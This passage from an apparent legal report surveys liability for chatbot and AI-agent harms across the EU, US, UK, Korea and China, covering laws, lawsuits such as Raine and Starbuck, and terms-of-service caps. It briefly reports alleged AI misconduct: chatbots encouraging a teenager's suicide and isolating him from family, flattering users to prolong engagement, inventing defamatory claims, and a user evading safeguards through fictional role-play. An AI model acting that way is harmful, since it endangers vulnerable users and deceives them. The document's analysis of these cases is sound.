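A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made the taxpayer's claim somewhat easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue under national fault rules. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, though the taxpayer would still have had to prove the fault.

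The European Commission withdrew its proposal on AI liability in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members want a new liability act, and one of them compared AI companies with the makers of exploding phone chargers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act sets safety duties for companies but doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation, so it cannot replace the withdrawn proposal.

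Many member states are also late with the product liability directive. By Reed Smith's count, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some will have caught up during the autumn, but Januschewsky found that Austria still had no government bill before its parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies, so until a country passes its law, a victim there generally has to sue under the old rules. Judges must still read those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

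The new rules cover only products released after 8 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 directive. A later update can bring an older chatbot under the new rules, but only if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless a product safety law sets its own test, that means a change in performance, purpose or type that the company's first risk assessment did not foresee and that adds to the danger. Victims and companies may therefore have to argue about which version of a chatbot caused the harm.

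### Fault and defences in American states

American negligence law takes account of the victim's own carelessness. California's general rule, summarised by the California Legislature (2025) in an analysis of an AI bill, excuses defendants to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. How much a victim receives depends on how the state divides fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied mock jurors in AI cases, explain the main rules using an injury worth $100,000. Suppose a criminal with no money uses an AI voice generator to fake a kidnapping, and a jury finds the victim 20% at fault, the company behind the generator 30% and the criminal 50%.

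| State's rule | What the victim can collect from the company |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability: any defendant may have to pay the full award | $80,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |

Many states compromise, for example by barring victims from recovering damages only if they are at least 50% or 51% to blame. The rule can matter more than the jury's view of the company, particularly when the other wrongdoer cannot pay.

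Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), justified the rule with cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The rule creates no new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. A developer that can no longer blame an autonomous AI may therefore make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did.

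Colorado repealed its broad AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The act, adopted in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk systems. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans or health care. It should apply from 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

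The new law's section on fault, § 6-1-1707, applies only to lawsuits over unlawful discrimination. Suppose a landlord rejects a family, relying on a tenant-scoring tool that discriminates by race. The court divides the fault between the landlord and the tool's developer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the landlord used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Using an automated tool is also no excuse for breaking the law, much as in California.

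None of this helps someone who received dangerous medical advice or lost their files. The Colorado law also exempts general chatbots if they are not sold or intended for such decisions and their usage policy prohibits that use. A developer can therefore help determine whether the law applies by writing its own policy.

Other states are considering wider rules. Illinois House Bill 5044 would classify chatbots as products for strict liability, according to Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some bills that would make businesses pay for losses caused by misleading answers from their customer service bots, and would rule out the defense that a bot is a separate legal entity. These bills would directly cover a case like Moffatt's. In April 2026, a citizens' group counted 25 states considering chatbot liability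 laws and three that had passed them, according to Hanson's *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI, and two bills introduced in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. Developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, and courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* discusses both provisions.

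Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits. The bill resembles operator liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where liability gives the expert a reason to check the AI's advice. It would work best if the published information let professionals judge how often the AI is wrong. The bill would change little for users who consult a chatbot without a professional.

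### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK left the EU before the directive was revised, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still reflects the old version. If the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right that pure software is unlikely to count as goods, most people harmed by a chatbot will have to prove negligence or a breach of contract. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland, however, must also implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, such as files, must repair the damage or pay for it if reasonable care would have prevented it. Recovering the tax penalty would require a claim for careless advice, like Moffatt's.

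South Korea's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable goods, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers standalone software. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people in advance that a service uses generative AI. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The fine goes to the state, and the Act does not give injured users a new right to compensation.

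### Duties to tell users

Like the Korean law, most laws that require companies to inform users about AI make them disclose that users are dealing with a machine, but not who is responsible for it. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They require chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Washington State requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups.

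Colorado's new law gives people more useful information, although only about important decisions. A company must tell people that it uses an automated tool before the tool influences such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language and tell them how to request more details, including the name of the tool and its developer. They can also ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A rejected applicant can therefore learn which companies were involved, which people harmed by AI often struggle to find out. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation first.

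The EU's AI Act gives individuals two rights. The first, in Article 85, lets anyone who suspects a breach of the act complain to the national authority that supervises the market. This right has applied since 2 August 2026. The authority uses complaints in its supervision but does not award compensation, and the act does not guarantee the complainant a decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can ask what role the system played and the main reasons for the decision. The article formally began to apply on the same day, but the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, until 2 December 2027. Since the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, it will probably have little effect before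 then. The right would not help someone who asked a general chatbot about their taxes, because no organisation used the chatbot to make a decision about that person.

### Duties to tell authorities

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

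Neither law requires the developer to tell an injured user anything. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a victim cannot get one through a public records request. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but without names. The definition of an incident also excludes most harms that consumers suffer, such as those from a wrong answer about tax. It includes deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from "catastrophic" risks, which in California means events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can report an incident to the Californian office, but doing so does not create a legal claim.

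In Europe, too, companies mostly report to officials. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able since August 2026 to demand information about safety practices and impose fines (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because the forum, here a public authority, can question the company and punish it. The injured person does not have that role and may never see the company's answers.

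### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

AI agents are systems that can act for a user as well as answer questions. Suppose a user in the EU asks an agent to buy a €40 kettle, and it orders a €400 coffee machine. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, points out that the product liability directive does not apply because the loss is purely financial. The user could try to recover the money from the bank, the shop or the agent's provider.

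EU payment law requires a bank to refund payments that its customer did not authorise, although the customer may have to pay up to €50 of the loss if a card or login was lost or stolen. If the user approved the coffee machine on a phone, even without reading the order properly, the payment was authorised and the bank owes no refund. If the agent had a general permission to spend, it is less clear whether that permission covered this purchase. Customers also lose their protection if they were grossly negligent with their login details, and a bank may argue that giving them to an agent was gross negligence.

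JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses, ActuIA reported. The warning does not change the law, but US rules for bank accounts give the bank a reasonable argument. If a customer gives a person access to an account, that person's payments do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop that person. It is uncertain whether an agent, or the company running it, counts as such a person. For credit cards, federal law limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who tells an agent to go shopping has given it at least some authority.

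The shop has usually done nothing wrong, and the contract is probably valid. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. This law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, but in this case the user's own agent bought the coffee machine by mistake. European consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a European user could return the coffee machine, though they might have to pay for postage. This right does not cover a hotel room booked for particular dates, a concert ticket or goods made to order. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so an American buyer depends on the shop's own policy.

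The user could still seek compensation from the company that provides the agent, but would have to show that the company broke its contract or was negligent, and its terms of service may limit what it owes. The user is therefore likely to bear the loss from a wrong hotel booking, or from most mistaken purchases in the United States, unless the shop or the provider agrees to a refund.

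## What has happened in court

People who sue over harm from chatbots rely on defamation and misleading advertising law as well as negligence and product liability. The number of cases is growing quickly. In November 2025 the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), which tracks AI litigation, counted six product liability suits against AI companies in the United States, only one of them against OpenAI, and six defamation suits. Less than a year later, its post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI alone. This count is unofficial and may be slightly off, since the link for one of the state suits leads to a complaint against Character.AI instead.

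Almost none of these cases has reached a verdict. A US lawsuit starts with a complaint, whose allegations may turn out to be false. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where both sides must hand over evidence. The judge can still end the case without a trial, by summary judgment, if the evidence could not persuade a reasonable jury. The parties can settle at any point, usually without anyone admitting fault.

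### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court that October. She also sued Google and the company's two founders, who had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death. According to Futurism, she argued that the company had recklessly released a dangerous product to the public, including teenagers.

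The company relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, it argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that the company compared the case to one from the 1980s against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, whose music a family had blamed for their son's death.

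The same comparison matters for product liability. American courts rarely treat the ideas in a book or song as a product. The EU's Court of Justice similarly refused to treat a newspaper's advice about horseradish as a product defect. If a chatbot's replies resemble lyrics, the family has a weak product liability claim and must also overcome the First Amendment.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She let the product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not over ideas or expressions in the conversations. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She kept Google in the case because of its alleged role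 in developing the technology.

The headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) goes further than the ruling. Conway only declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds before hearing any evidence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory, and she did leave the main constitutional question open. But free speech protection does not rule out every claim about words, since speakers can still be liable for fraud and defamation. A court could accept that a chatbot's output is speech and still hold the company liable for designing the app carelessly.

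Conway's distinction between design and expression would have been hard to apply at trial. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A character's reply to a suicidal teenager is harder to classify. The company trained the model to stay in character, which is a design choice, but the harm comes from what the reply says. The same reply could be evidence of a defect or protected expression, depending on how a court describes it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury had to decide.

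### Duty, foreseeability and causation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In their complaint, they say Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and then began confiding in it. They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from talking to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

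According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that OpenAI already had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material. This argument is useful in negligence because OpenAI would struggle to call a precaution unaffordable if it had already built the technology for another purpose.

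OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had found information about suicide elsewhere. It also said that he had evaded the safeguards by pretending to write about a fictional character, which broke its terms of use. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

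Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to causation because OpenAI can argue that he might have died even without ChatGPT. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although there are exceptions. But California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It does not have to be the only factor, so an existing illness would not automatically defeat the claim.

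OpenAI's argument that the teenager evaded its safeguards could reduce its share of the fault, though a distressed teenager could be expected to try. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care. They may also help the parents, because if the safeguards detected a danger that many times, OpenAI can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The dispute would then be about whether repeating a referral was enough.

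No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar California suits are now part of one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, and that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Coordination should reduce the risk that California judges decide the same question differently.

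The suit over a shooting at Florida State University raises a harder question about duty, because the victim was not the user. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six on campus. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, on the time, place and weapons (Fortune, 2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She claims that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS.

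OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The motion was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

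People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person threatened by a patient. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. Even in California, the exception depends on a professional relationship and usually on a known target, and a chatbot conversation may involve neither.

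Joshi's case is probably stronger if it concerns the design of ChatGPT rather than a failure to warn the police. OpenAI would have had to recognise that this particular user was dangerous before it could warn the police, but it only had to foresee this kind of harm to build a chatbot that refuses to help plan an attack, as in the Law Commission's example of the household robot.

A duty to warn would also have drawbacks. Suppose a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence, and a detection system identifies all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. The system would produce about 100,000 false alarms, or 100 for every real threat. Staff could check the alarms before the company called the police, but they would have to read many private conversations.

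### False statements about real people

In defamation cases, the wrong is the false statement itself. In the main US judgment so far, a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company after ChatGPT produced text for a journalist that falsely described him as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

Judge Meghan Adams discussed that decision in a later case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). By her account, the Georgia court considered whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have been misled and whether the journalist actually believed the statement. The evidence did not support Walters on either point. OpenAI had shown that users saw warnings about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this output would probably be false.

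These facts were very favourable to OpenAI. The journalist did not believe the accusation or publish it, so it did little damage. If an employer rejected an applicant because of a similar answer, the applicant would have a much better case.

In *Starbuck*, the statements allegedly spread much further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 for 22 statements generated by its AI tools. He alleges that the tools falsely described him as having a criminal record and facing accusations of sexual assault, and that they invented sources for such claims. He had complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024 and written to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025, all before any of the 22 statements appeared. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

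Google argued instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged any damages, any recipients of the statements or any "actual malice". Both sides accept for now that he is a public figure, so he must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible, not probable, at this stage. She did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

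Some of the allegations rest on the AI's output about itself. Starbuck claims the AI produced text saying that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a system he also accuses of constantly making things up. Adams thought the AI might have had access to such information and reported it accurately, so she would not disregard the allegation before discovery. The output is likely to be poor evidence at trial, because a language model can produce a precise figure without any records to support it.

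The letters could matter more. Software has no beliefs, so a public figure trying to prove actual malice must look for a person who knew about the falsehood. If the letters identified specific false statements, they could show that someone at Google knew about them and failed to act. But Adams had not seen the letters, so it is unclear which statements they mentioned or who read them.

Her decision does not contradict the Georgia one, because Walters lost after discovery had produced evidence, while Starbuck can only now seek it. Google also wants to rely on its warnings that the AI can be wrong, but Adams had no evidence of what users saw and left that issue for later.

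In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Grok had generated a post on the social network X stating that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, although Campact says donations pay for its work. The court attributed the statement to xAI because the company ran the account that published it. Campact sought an order to stop xAI repeating the claim, not damages, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. Because the decision is interim and concerns a public post, it does not settle who is liable for a false statement in a private chat.

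The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a damages case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a university, then offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI cannot make a binding promise of its own and that the company had not made one through the chatbot. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken technical steps to reduce them, and Liang had not shown an actual loss.

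The Hangzhou court, like the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, refused to treat the chatbot as a separate legal person, but the claimant, Liang, lost. Liang had asked a general chatbot about another organisation, whereas Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares. A person may therefore have a better claim against a deployer that gives false information about its own business than against the provider of a general chatbot.

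### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but usually not the platform. AI companies would benefit greatly if Section 230 also covered what their chatbots write.

The main rulings on chatbots do not support the claim in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) that courts had already rejected this defence. None of Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* involved Section 230, and Adams did not rule on it. Garcia argued that Section 230 did not apply to Character.AI, but Conway's decision concerned the First Amendment and product liability. The Georgia court decided Walters's case under defamation law. Courts have rejected the defence in some lawsuits over the design of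 social media apps, which may have caused the confusion.

AI companies have mostly not tested Section 230 as a defence. They have good reason to hesitate, because the law does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer appears to be at least partly responsible for them. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

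A case would be less clear if an AI search tool copied a defamatory sentence word for word from a website, because the company could argue that the website had provided the sentence. That argument would not help the company if the AI had invented the accusation, as Starbuck alleges.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue on the public's behalf. The eight states share outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

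The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled consumers, especially parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe when the company knew of serious risks. The risks they cite include encouraging suicide and violence, supporting delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of making its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

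This approach avoids some of the problems in the Raine and Florida State University cases. To prove deception under consumer protection law, a state generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead people about something important, but usually not that a particular conversation caused a particular death. The First Amendment is also a weaker defence because it does not protect misleading advertising. But a company can make a dangerous product without lying about it, and general statements such as "we take safety seriously" may be too vague to count as deceptive.

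Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and protect users better. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. That restriction goes well beyond correcting what OpenAI tells its customers, and a judge might struggle to connect it to deceptive advertising. The judge would also have to decide how OpenAI could demonstrate alignment, which researchers disagree about.

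OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for younger users. New safeguards could reduce the need for a court order, but they would not make earlier statements about safety accurate. By early December, no court had ruled on OpenAI's liability in these suits.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June on ten counts, which include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices. The state is seeking damages, the return of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each person misled, and 100,000 Floridians were misled, the maximum would be $1 billion. If it counted each misleading advertisement once, the maximum might be less than $1 million.

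The states can build on Meta's August 2026 settlement of claims that its social networks had harmed children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts that settlement at $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts it at $16.7 billion. A settlement of that size with OpenAI could change ChatGPT for all its users, but it might not compensate those already injured, because civil penalties normally go to the state.

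### Why there are few precedents

The main cases had reached very different stages by early December 2026:

| Case | Stage reached | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states against OpenAI | Complaints filed | Nothing on liability yet |
| *Raine* | OpenAI has answered the complaint | Nothing on liability yet |
| Florida State University | Motion to dismiss apparently undecided | Nothing on liability yet |
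| *Starbuck* | Motion to dismiss denied | The allegations could support a claim |
| *Garcia* | Settled after most claims survived | The claims could proceed; liability never decided |
| Campact against xAI | Interim injunction | xAI had to stop repeating the statement |
| Walters against OpenAI | Summary judgment | OpenAI was not liable |
| Liang's claim in Hangzhou | Final judgment | The company was not liable |

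*Garcia* could have produced the first important appeal ruling on whether chatbot output is speech, but it settled before a higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A defendant in a US federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE notes. It normally needs special permission or has to wait for the case to end. Other judges can find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

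Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by ABC 17 News. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. The terms were not public, so another family could not use them to judge what a similar claim might be worth.

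An AI company facing dozens of lawsuits has more at stake in a precedent than a single family suing it. It may offer generous settlements in the cases it is most likely to lose and fight the weaker ones. Published judgments would then make claims against AI companies look less promising than they are. But a company might also settle a weak claim to avoid an expensive or embarrassing trial, so a settlement is poor evidence of who was at fault.

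Families also have good reasons to settle. They avoid years of litigation, the risk of losing, and having a child's private messages read out in court. But a confidential settlement provides only part of what Bovens meant by accountability, because the company may pay heavily while the public learns little about what the company knew or why it made its choices.

Early rulings can also mislead people. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that Garcia's early win would encourage more suits and might give claimants false hope. The number of suits has since increased, though other causes probably contributed. Too few of the new cases have reached a judgment to show whether the hope was false.

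### Harms that nobody litigates

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often AI services harm people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Around 80 lawsuits is tiny by comparison, but the difference doesn't show whether ChatGPT has contributed to almost no deaths or to thousands. Many of those users would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have found help through the chatbot. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, and a lawsuit about one person doesn't provide that comparison.

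Cases that reach a court also tend to involve large losses. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the award, commonly about a third. A third of Moffatt's $650.88 in damages would be about $217, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. A person who loses a few hundred dollars through bad tax advice is therefore unlikely to sue without a cheap tribunal like the one Moffatt used. Others may have to go to private arbitration, where the outcome often stays confidential.

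Which harms become visible also depends on access to evidence. Adam Raine's parents found his chatbot conversations on his phone after his death. A family without access to the phone might never suspect that a chatbot was involved, and someone rejected for a job may not know that the employer had asked a chatbot about them.

The rapid growth in lawsuits does not show that AI services have become more dangerous. More people use them than in 2025, and publicity about one case can lead other families to recognise a similar pattern or find a lawyer.

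## What providers' terms of service say

People who lose money because of a chatbot usually accepted a contract with the company behind it when they opened an account, and they probably never read it. The company wrote the contract, which may limit what the company has to pay, send disputes to an arbitrator instead of a judge, and make the customer pay if the chatbot harms somebody else.

### An audit of six services

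Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a customer in the EU. They used copies archived on 6 November 2025 and included a linked page only if the company had made it part of the contract, which still left 21 documents.

Two annotators read each service's terms and answered the same 59 questions, such as whether the company promised any level of accuracy and who was liable for an output that broke its rules. Their answers differed in 86 places, which they resolved with an adjudicator experienced in legal texts. Copilot's five documents accounted for 24 of the differences, and Le Chat's single document accounted for two. The terms link on Copilot's website led to a marketing page, and the researchers found the Copilot-specific terms only through a web search.

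The six contracts were nearly identical on the main points. All the companies disclaimed warranties, and none promised a measurable level of accuracy, performance or availability. (The study is inconsistent about Google, which it lists among the six but later excludes from those that offer their service "as is".) All six companies could change the service without notice. The contracts made users solely responsible for their prompts and the chatbot's outputs, and no company accepted liability for outputs. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no company explained how to keep an output within the rules. Paying customers got the same terms as everyone else.

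Here, "liability for outputs" means liability for an output that breaks the company's own requirements, for example by copying a protected work. The annotators did not ask about users who lose money by believing a wrong answer. Those users bear the loss mainly because of warranty disclaimers and, in some contracts, a cap on damages, which the 59 questions did not cover.

Pandit and colleagues call the users' responsibilities unworkable because users control only part of what goes into an output. The provider trained the model, adds its own instructions to each request and runs filters that users cannot inspect. The argument is most convincing when the user has no warning of a problem. Someone who asks for an original poem can't tell that the chatbot has copied one, whereas someone who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character can guess that it may infringe copyright.

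Mistral, which runs Le Chat, also barred the "customer" from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. The clause makes more sense for businesses, which can have reporting duties under the AI Act, but Mistral did not exempt individuals. The act lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, so Mistral would probably struggle to enforce the clause against a consumer, though the clause could still discourage consumers from complaining.

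The study covers only six services and applies only EU law. It also leaves out advertising and on-screen warnings, which affect what customers can expect. In March 2026 Pandit and colleagues reported that several companies had changed their documents since the analysis began, although a preliminary check found many of the same problems. Above all, Pandit and colleagues read the contracts but did not study how companies use them. A company might never invoke a harsh clause, or might quietly refund customers who complain.

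### What the clauses leave of a $5,000 loss

Suppose a subscriber in the United States asks a chatbot when an insurance claim is due, gets the wrong date and loses a $5,000 payout. The terms OpenAI introduced in January 2026 apply if the chatbot is ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies if it is Claude.

The subscriber's first obstacle would be the warranty disclaimer. Both companies offer their service "as is" and refuse to promise that it is accurate, so the subscriber could hardly claim that they broke such a promise and would have to prove negligence or some other wrong. OpenAI also requires users to check outputs before relying on them, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on anything they have not confirmed independently. Either company would therefore argue that the subscriber should have called the insurer.

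Microsoft's terms went further, describing Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and telling users not to rely on it for important advice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. The company dismissed the wording as outdated, but it had rewritten the terms only the previous October. In the same document, Microsoft welcomes users to "your personal AI companion" (Microsoft, 2025). A customer could cite such marketing as evidence of what the company had led people to expect.

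The next obstacle is the limit on damages. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost data, and might argue that the missed payout was one of these. Anthropic also excludes direct losses, which, taken literally, would leave nothing to claim. Both companies cap any liability that remains. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic counts only six months of payments.

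| Monthly fee | Most OpenAI would pay | Loss left with the user | Most Anthropic would pay | Loss left with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $4,900 | $100 | $4,900 |
| $20 | $240 | $4,760 | $120 | $4,880 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $2,600 | $1,200 | $3,800 |

These figures are for a user who has subscribed for at least a year, wins the case and has a claim that the other exclusions don't bar. The subscriber would have to pay OpenAI about $417 a month, or Anthropic about $833, for the cap to cover the whole loss.

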